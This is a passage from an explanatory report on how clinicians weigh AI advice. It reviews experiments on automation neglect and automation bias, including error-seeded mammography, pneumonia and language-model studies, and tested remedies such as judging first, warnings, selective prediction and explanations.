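### When the model gives only a verdict

CheXpert gave the radiologists a probability. Many clinical systems give only an alert or a category, such as "high risk", and people may respond to these differently. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this kind of advice with a version of the photograph task that Caplin and colleagues used. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown process that produces the advice.) In the study, 377 US residents estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. They then received a model's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates.

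The participants' own estimates favored the right answer 61% of the time, and the model was right 76% of the time. Even so, participants left their estimates unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The researchers fitted the same kind of equation as Agarwal and colleagues and found a weight of 0.51 on the model's estimate and 0.78 on the participant's own, which is again automation neglect, though milder.

But the equation described these participants poorly. It accounted for 42% of the predictable variation in their answers, while two other rules accounted for more than 90%. Under the simpler of these rules, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the model's verdict and otherwise move it part of the way towards 50%. Moving it all the way to 50% would be the smallest change that brought it into line with the verdict. The typical participant who disagreed went 56% of the way.

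The rule and the log-odds equation make very different predictions about confident people. If someone gives a 2% chance that a person is over 21 and then sees the verdict "More likely Over 21", the rule predicts a new estimate of 0.44 × 2% + 0.56 × 50%, or about 29%, while the log-odds equation predicts less than 10%. In the experiment, people did change their estimates most when the model contradicted a view they held with confidence.

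The rule also predicts that people do not change their estimates when the model agrees with them. On average, participants who gave a probability above about 62% did not raise it when the model classified the face as "over 21". If the model's verdict were independent evidence, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.75, and a participant who was 70% sure should have become 87% sure. But both judgments were based on the same face, so part of the agreement was to be expected. Ignoring it may therefore be less of a mistake than this calculation suggests.

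Half of the participants received details of the model's training and accuracy, including how often it classified people as "over 21" when they were and when they were not. The same patterns appeared in both groups, so ignorance of the model's error rates does not seem to explain them. Participants also differed in which of three rules described them best. The log-odds equation best described 38% of them, the largest share, even though it fit the pooled data worst.

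The participants were members of the public guessing ages, and they may have had little idea how good their guesses were. A doctor deciding whether to act on a sepsis alert has training, other evidence and far more at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that the weights estimated for radiologists who saw probabilities may not apply to clinicians who see alerts. If clinicians behave like these participants, an alert will mostly affect those who disagree with it, and will affect them most when they are most confident.

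### Distrust, override and disuse

Agarwal and colleagues compare the low weight clinicians give the model with *algorithm aversion*, the subject of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. The term originally described people who wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A clinician who remembers one absurd prediction may discount all later ones, even if colleagues make such mistakes more often.

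The radiologists' opinions give this explanation little support. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the model was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice. Of the 104 who added comments about it, 57 described it as helpful. People can evidently approve of a model and still give it too little weight, so a hospital cannot tell from a satisfaction survey whether its clinicians are using a model well.

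Clinicians can also underweight advice that is a diagnosis instead of a probability. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, clinicians kept their own wrong answers after GPT-5 had offered the right one. A suggested diagnosis has no likelihood ratio, so it is harder to say how much weight they should have given it. They had to judge whether an unfamiliar suggestion was better than their own, and for a difficult case that may take as much knowledge as making the diagnosis.

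Clinicians' willingness to override a model can also change as they use it. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study rejected fewer of the software's findings by the second year, so the weight clinicians give a model in a short experiment may differ from the weight they eventually give it in practice.

All of these measurements also assume that the clinician looks at the output, and outside experiments many do not. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in the United States, attributes the poor uptake of such systems to lack of trust, disruption of clinicians' work and alert fatigue (the tendency to stop responding after too many alarms). Only lack of trust concerns the quality of the model's estimates. Even a doctor who would weigh a warning correctly gains nothing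 from it if they have no time to open the screen it appears on.

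## When do clinicians follow a model that is wrong?

Clinicians can give a model too little weight on average, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did, and still make serious mistakes when it is wrong. In experiments where the model's output was wrong, even very experienced clinicians lost much of their accuracy. The harm in practice depends on how often the model is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

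### False alarms and missed findings

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error that a wrong output can lead to. A clinician makes a *commission error* by acting on the wrong output, such as a false alarm, and an *omission error* by missing a problem because the model did not flag it.

Clinicians make commission errors in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients were unnecessarily given drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

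Omission errors are harder to discover than false alarms. A false alarm often leads to another test, which can expose the mistake. When a model flags nothing and the clinician agrees, nobody orders a test, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient returns with more advanced disease.

A clinician can make an omission error for different reasons. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes automation bias, which is relying too much on a system's output, from *automation complacency*, which is monitoring the system poorly. Complacency is more likely when the system is very reliable, because people who rarely see an error gradually become less watchful. A radiologist with automation bias might notice a suspicious shadow but dismiss it because the model did not mark it, while a complacent radiologist might never look at that part of the image. An hour-long experiment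 in which the model makes many errors can detect automation bias, but it is a poor test of whether vigilance falls over months.

One way to measure automation bias is to count how often someone gives a right answer alone and a wrong one after seeing a wrong output. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimates. The experts were more accurate overall with the model, but about 7% of the time they went from a right answer to a wrong one. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without the model, since people do not always give the same answer when they judge an image twice. Time pressure did not make the reversals more common, but it made the errors larger.

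### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

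| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the model's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

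These figures do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. If the very experienced group would have been right 70% of the time alone, the right suggestions added about 12 points of the 37-point gap and the wrong ones took away about 25. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to practice. The radiologists also had some reason to trust a suggestion that followed ten correct ones in a row.

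*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided readings, and used a commercial model, Lunit. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the model and again with it six weeks later. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes both times. They chose the cases so that the model missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

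For the 14 cancers that the model missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the model and 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of them alone, but only five or six with the model. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study with a similar result, in which wrong prompts from earlier detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided.

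False alarms did not do the same harm. On the 14 cases where the model wrongly flagged something, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the model to 39% with it, so they correctly cleared more of these women. The 21% means that most of these images also looked suspicious to readers working alone. The model scored each flagged region from 0 to 100 and displayed scores of 10 or more, so a low score may have reassured some readers.

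Another possible explanation is the order of the readings, since everyone read without the model first. If the readers had become more reluctant to call anything cancer by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking offers some evidence against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the model was wrong, whereas a general reluctance should have affected the other cases too.

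When the model had missed a cancer, readers' eyes paused on points in the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the model. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems small when detections fell by nearly half, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it. We can't tell from an average rate, because it doesn't measure whether a reader's eyes ever rested on the tumour.

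Less experienced readers may be more vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false alarm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the model but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the model. Experience seems to protect readers better from false alarms than from a model's misses, perhaps because a false alarm gives them a spot to check.

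### A model made wrong on purpose

The errors in these mammography studies had no common cause that a reader could have discovered. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested errors that followed a rule. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

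Each participant first diagnosed two patients without a model, then six with one. Three of the six had predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three had predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

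The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points. The 226 clinicians in the explanation group saw the model's predictions and a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
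| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's harm was about four times as large as the standard model's benefit. The heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, although the true reduction might be as large as 7 points.

In principle, clinicians could detect the bias from the heatmaps, which could highlight low bone density, a feature that is common in people over 80 and has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a heatmap only marks a place on the image. The clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was using it to estimate age, and conclude that the prediction was useless for this patient. A busy clinician may take the same highlighted area as evidence for the prediction.

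### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model gives reasons in fluent prose, which might make an error either easier to catch or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

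Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the loss averaged about 28 points in the cases with errors.

The trial still compared wrong advice with right advice. No group worked without the model, so some of the 28 points may reflect the missing benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

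### Evidence that contradicts the model

The clinicians in these experiments got no feedback on their answers. In practice, doctors sometimes see what happens to their patients and might learn from the outcomes that a model is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients in both groups recovered at the same rates. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

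In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
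| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug worked, the label led physicians to withhold it from many patients who would have benefited. Physicians also gave the drug when it did not work, and believed that it helped.

The physicians' choices kept them from seeing some of the evidence, much as selective labels do in hospital records. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. In the second, a typical physician gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 of these patients and saw about 16 of them recover, so the drug seemed to work, although the same share would have recovered without it.

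Some continued trust in the labels was reasonable, because with so few patients in each group, chance alone could easily make the recovery rates of treated patients differ by 15 percentage points. The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to defend, because each physician could compare about 34 treated patients with 26 untreated ones. Even without AI, people often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway, so only the gap between the two ratings, about 20 points, can be attributed to the label.

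The task was also much simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own work. But the readers in the mammography studies were experts at a familiar task, and wrong outputs still misled them.

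Evidence from real clinics is sparse. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote clinical notes that were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not insert errors to see whether the doctors would catch them.

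### Would any wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that what researchers call automation bias is the effect of wrong information from any source. A wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also mislead a doctor. If they are right, the experiments show a weakness in how doctors use advice in general, not one specific to advice from machines.

A clinician who gives a model exactly the weight it deserves will still sometimes be misled by it. Suppose a radiologist correctly raises the estimated probability of pneumonia from 20% to 60% because of the model's output, and the patient turns out not to have it. The model caused the error even though the radiologist reasoned correctly. A loss of accuracy when the model is wrong therefore does not prove that clinicians give it too much weight. Showing that would also require knowing how much weight the output deserved, which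 most of these experiments cannot establish.

Researchers could test the objection by giving clinicians the same wrong advice on the same cases and randomly telling them that it came from a model or from a colleague. If clinicians are less accurate when told it came from a model, believing that the advice is automated adds to their errors. A third group with no advice would show the total harm from the wrong advice, but testing the objection doesn't require one.

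In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists, reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% did so in neither. Among the other physicians, 42% did so in both cases and 17% in neither.

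The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. This result favours the objection, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of the label. The advice was a written diagnosis, so the experiment could not test what happens when a model marks nothing on an image, the situation in which readers in Taib and colleagues' study lost the most accuracy.

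Other comparisons of advice sources disagree on the direction of any difference. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube's group gave physicians only correct advice, and the physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from AI. If the "AI" label makes people follow advice more readily, it should also make wrong advice more harmful.

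Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found the reverse. They gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of suspected urinary infection, then a result that the doctors believed came from either an AI tool or a familiar urine dipstick test. The two were equally accurate, and the doctors knew how accurate. The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool, so a wrong result would have misled them less if it came from AI. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, whereas the breast screening readers seem to have trusted the model when it found nothing.

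On balance, the evidence gives little reason to think that doctors are especially inclined to believe machines. But a model's errors can still do harm. A model that is wrong about elderly patients can repeat the error for every elderly patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague with the same mistaken belief misleads only the few doctors who ask for advice.

### How often the model is wrong

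Researchers need to see many responses to wrong outputs, so they make wrong outputs common in their studies. The table shows how common they were and what the researchers compared them with.

| Study | Cases with a wrong or biased output | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | right output |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | no output |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | no output |
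| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6, in one group | right output |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 2 of 8 | right output |

If a model used in practice errs less often, the average harm will be smaller. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the model is wrong, $L$ the accuracy that clinicians lose in those cases and $G$ the accuracy they gain in the others, both compared with working alone. The average change in accuracy is

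$$(1-e)\,G - e\,L$$

and the model does more good than harm as long as

$$e < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of clinicians who saw no heatmaps rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 with the biased one. The gain and loss would cancel out if about 20% of predictions (2.9/14.2) were like the biased model's. At 10%, accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points on average, and at 30% it would fall by about 1.4. With heatmaps, the break-even share is about 33%, mostly because the gain from the standard model was larger.

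These figures are rough. The standard model also made mistakes, so 2.9 points understates the gain from a right prediction. The break-even point ranges from 3%, using the least favourable ends of the published ranges for $G$ and $L$, to 42%, using the most favourable.

The sum also treats all errors as equally bad, which is seldom true. In breast screening, missed cancers matter most. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and the model misses eight of them. With the sensitivities that Taib and colleagues measured, a reader working alone would find about 5.7 of those eight, and a reader using the model would find 3.1, or 2.6 fewer. To make up for this, the model would have to raise the reader's sensitivity for the other 72 cancers by about 3.6 percentage points. If the model missed 24 of the 80, the required increase for the other 56 would be almost 14 points.

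The loss per error may depend on how often errors occur. If clinicians become less watchful when a model is nearly always right, as AHRQ warns, they will catch fewer of its rare mistakes, and $L$ will be larger than in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong. The loss also depends on how much work it takes to correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

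A model's error rate can also change after clinicians have learned to trust it. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that an update to the model or to the mammography machine could alter the model's performance without even experienced radiologists noticing. They would then keep trusting its output as much as they did before the update.

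## What helps clinicians rely on a model only when it is right?

A good remedy would make clinicians reject more of a model's wrong outputs without also rejecting more of its right ones. Most remedies that researchers have tested seem instead to change how much clinicians follow the model in general. A remedy that lowers trust in all of the model's outputs reduces both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the model errs.

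### Judging before seeing the output

A clinician who records a judgement before seeing the model's output should be less likely to simply adopt the model's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the model's output together with each image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise them.

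The radiologists who judged first reported 65% of the abnormalities that the model flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. After seeing the model's output, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, even though they had disagreed with it on well over a thousand. They also found the model less useful than the other group did, but judging first did not make them noticeably slower.

The table shows how accurate the two groups were on the abnormalities that radiologists usually agree about.

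| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Judgement recorded first | 94% | 66% |

With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the model is wrong about 60 of 1,000 possible abnormalities, which was roughly its error rate in the whole study. Judging first would prevent about 2 errors among those 60 and add about 19 among the other 940. In general, if a measure raises accuracy by $a$ when the model is wrong and lowers it by $b$ when the model is right, it helps only if the model's error rate is above

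$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

Here that is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. A model that was wrong so often would have little place in a clinic.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. The radiologists who judged first missed slightly fewer real abnormalities, both when the model was right (8% versus 11%) and when it was wrong (25% versus 27%). When the model was right, their extra errors were false alarms. If these small differences are real, a clinic that worried most about missed disease might still prefer to have radiologists judge first.

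Seeing a good model's output early can also help. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis.

### Marking doubtful advice

Another approach is to tell clinicians which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

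Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

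That average combines cases where the advice was wrong with cases where it was right, so very different effects could produce it. The splits in this table are invented.

| Change with wrong advice | Change with right advice | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if 10% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the last row, the warnings make physicians more suspicious of good advice as well as bad. They would help in the trial but do harm in a clinic where only a tenth of the advice was wrong, so the overall result cannot show how much the warnings would help in practice.

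The traffic light also has to be accurate. If the other language models share ChatGPT's mistake, a physician may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and trust that diagnosis more. Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own.

A system can also hide doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The model gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When a prediction was wrong, some clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them.

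Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the conditions that the model got wrong. This fell to 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the loss, but patients who needed treatment then went untreated more often than when clinicians had no model. The increase was largest among clinicians who had never used AI in their clinical work.

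These clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to the other two conditions. They behaved differently than they would have without the model, although researchers who simulate such systems usually assume no difference.

The test also favored the method, because the researchers used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They therefore hid every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A hospital would have to guess which predictions were wrong.

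### A recommendation, a choice or a warning

Less forceful advice might leave clinicians more room to think for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians decided how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case.

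The researchers chose complex cases, where the model was weak. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than what the patients' own doctors did, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. In the experiment, each physician saw one of three forms of advice and also decided one case without advice. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the experts' highest rating, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

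| Form of advice | Physicians' choices | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the most forceful advice, a single recommendation, did best of the three groups given advice, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. But none of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without advice, so the trial does not establish that even the single recommendation helped.

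Physicians often adapted the recommendation instead of accepting or ignoring it. They might, for example, give the suggested amount of fluid but change the vasopressors. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of those who saw it chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of those who had not seen it. In these cases, the neighbouring treatments were far more often among the best than treatments further away were. When the recommendation was good, seeing it made physicians much less likely to choose a neighbouring treatment.

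Adaptation did not remove the risk of copying. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. A few physicians, most of whom had seen a single recommendation, said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Some physicians who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions confusing.

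Flagging a risk instead of recommending an action did reduce harm in a simpler task. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and send either medical help or the police. Some received advice from a model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The model either recommended calling the police or flagged a risk of violence.

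When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. With a flag, the ratio was 0.87, which is compatible with no influence. But the flag also reduced the ratio for an unbiased model, from 2.74 to 1.57. The experiment measured how much clinicians followed the advice, not whether their decisions were right, so we can't tell from it how much useful advice they lost.

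Flags can influence clinicians even when the model's confidence has barely changed. In the veterinary study, a red triangle appeared when the model's confidence reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the output with the image, crossing that threshold raised the chance of reporting an abnormality by an estimated 24 percentage points, although the model was hardly more confident just above it than just below. The increase was 11 points among those who judged the image before seeing the output.

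### A bare risk or a risk with an action

Clinicians sometimes do not know what to do with a prediction. Kappen and colleagues studied this in a Dutch university hospital, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. In the first study, *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (2014), they randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists to see each patient's predicted risk on a screen or to work as usual. The anaesthetists who saw the risk gave about twice as many preventive drugs, and gave more of them to high-risk patients. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

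The researchers then added a recommended treatment to the risk assessments. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared 1,483 patients before and after the change. This time the odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40%, and by 55% among high-risk patients.

In interviews and a survey, anaesthetists reported that using a predicted probability without a recommendation took a lot of effort, particularly when they usually decided by intuition. With a recommendation, they do not have to work out what to do about a given risk. However, somebody else has chosen the risk threshold for acting, and the recommendation does not help them recognise a patient whose predicted risk is wrong.

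Comparing the two studies is not a fair test of the two formats. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, point out that 34 of the 42 anaesthetists in the second study had taken part in the first and knew its results, which may have led them to prescribe more drugs. The researchers still consider the recommendation a plausible cause because prescribing and nausea both changed most in high-risk patients. They could not tell why extra drugs had failed to reduce nausea in the first study.

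### Explaining the advice

An explanation should help clinicians spot a model's error by showing where the reasoning fails. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' earlier experiment gave little sign of where it failed, but a language model can give its explanation in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from images and short descriptions. Some worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's answer as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

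Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without the model. The gains from the plain diagnosis and the list were smaller and could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice do little to support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the list, they gave the model's top answer 80.0% of the time.

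Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% with the plain format, and 65% when judged by the first diagnosis on its list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences in accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That restriction left fewer cases in which a difference could appear. The percentages for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format.

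The list may have done harm by seeming complete. A radiologist who sees five possible diagnoses may not consider others, and so miss the right one when it is not listed.

### Training and feedback

Training alone has shown little benefit. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still did much worse with flawed advice, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In Kappen and colleagues' first study, the anaesthetists who saw the predicted risks attended several teaching sessions about the model. After a year, each received an email with the nausea rates for their own patients and the whole hospital, and the number of preventive drugs they had given. Their patients still had about as much nausea as their colleagues' patients.

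In a later study of 57,401 patients, *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, clinicians also received emails about their own patients, followed by treatment recommendations before operations. They followed the treatment guidance somewhat more often, but the study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

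Clinicians learn from this kind of feedback how their patients fared, but not when to trust the model. To learn that, they need to know who was right when they and the model disagreed. Suppose a radiologist and a model disagreed about 50 images last year, and the model was right about 24. This suggests that neither deserves more trust. But if the model was right in 18 of the 20 disagreements about possible lung nodules and only 6 of the 30 about possibly enlarged hearts, the radiologist has learned to take its advice seriously on nodules and to be wary of it on hearts.

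Some evidence suggests that such feedback could work. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people and models did better together in experiments with feedback, though the feedback was not randomly assigned. But knowing the outcomes alone may not be enough. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments learned what happened to every imaginary patient they treated and still believed in meaningless labels, partly because they left so few patients untreated for comparison. Similarly, a hospital that reviewed only the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed would never find the cancers that both had missed.

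## Does model assistance improve care for real patients?

Trials with patients have had mixed results. In Sweden, radiologists working with a model found more breast cancers and did fewer readings than those working without one. In six US hospitals, an almost perfectly accurate kidney alert had no overall benefit, and at two of them more patients died with it than without it. In Kenyan clinics, a language model improved clinicians' records, but a randomised trial did not establish that patients did better.

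### From a prediction to an outcome

A correct prediction helps a patient only if it reaches a clinician in time. The clinician must then notice it, believe it and take an effective action they would not otherwise have taken.

Losses at each step compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients with a dangerous infection. Doctors are already treating 60 of them, so the alert could help only the other 40. Doctors notice the alert for 30 of these, believe it for 15 and start treatment earlier for 12. If earlier treatment saves one patient in ten, the 100 correct alerts save about one life. If doctors noticed all 40 alerts, and believed and acted on them at the same rates, the alerts would still save only 1.6 lives on average. If earlier treatment made no difference, the alerts would save no lives, however accurate the model was.

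In Kappen and colleagues' first study of nausea after surgery, the anaesthetists gave more preventive drugs, but this did not clearly reduce nausea.

### Breast screening in Sweden

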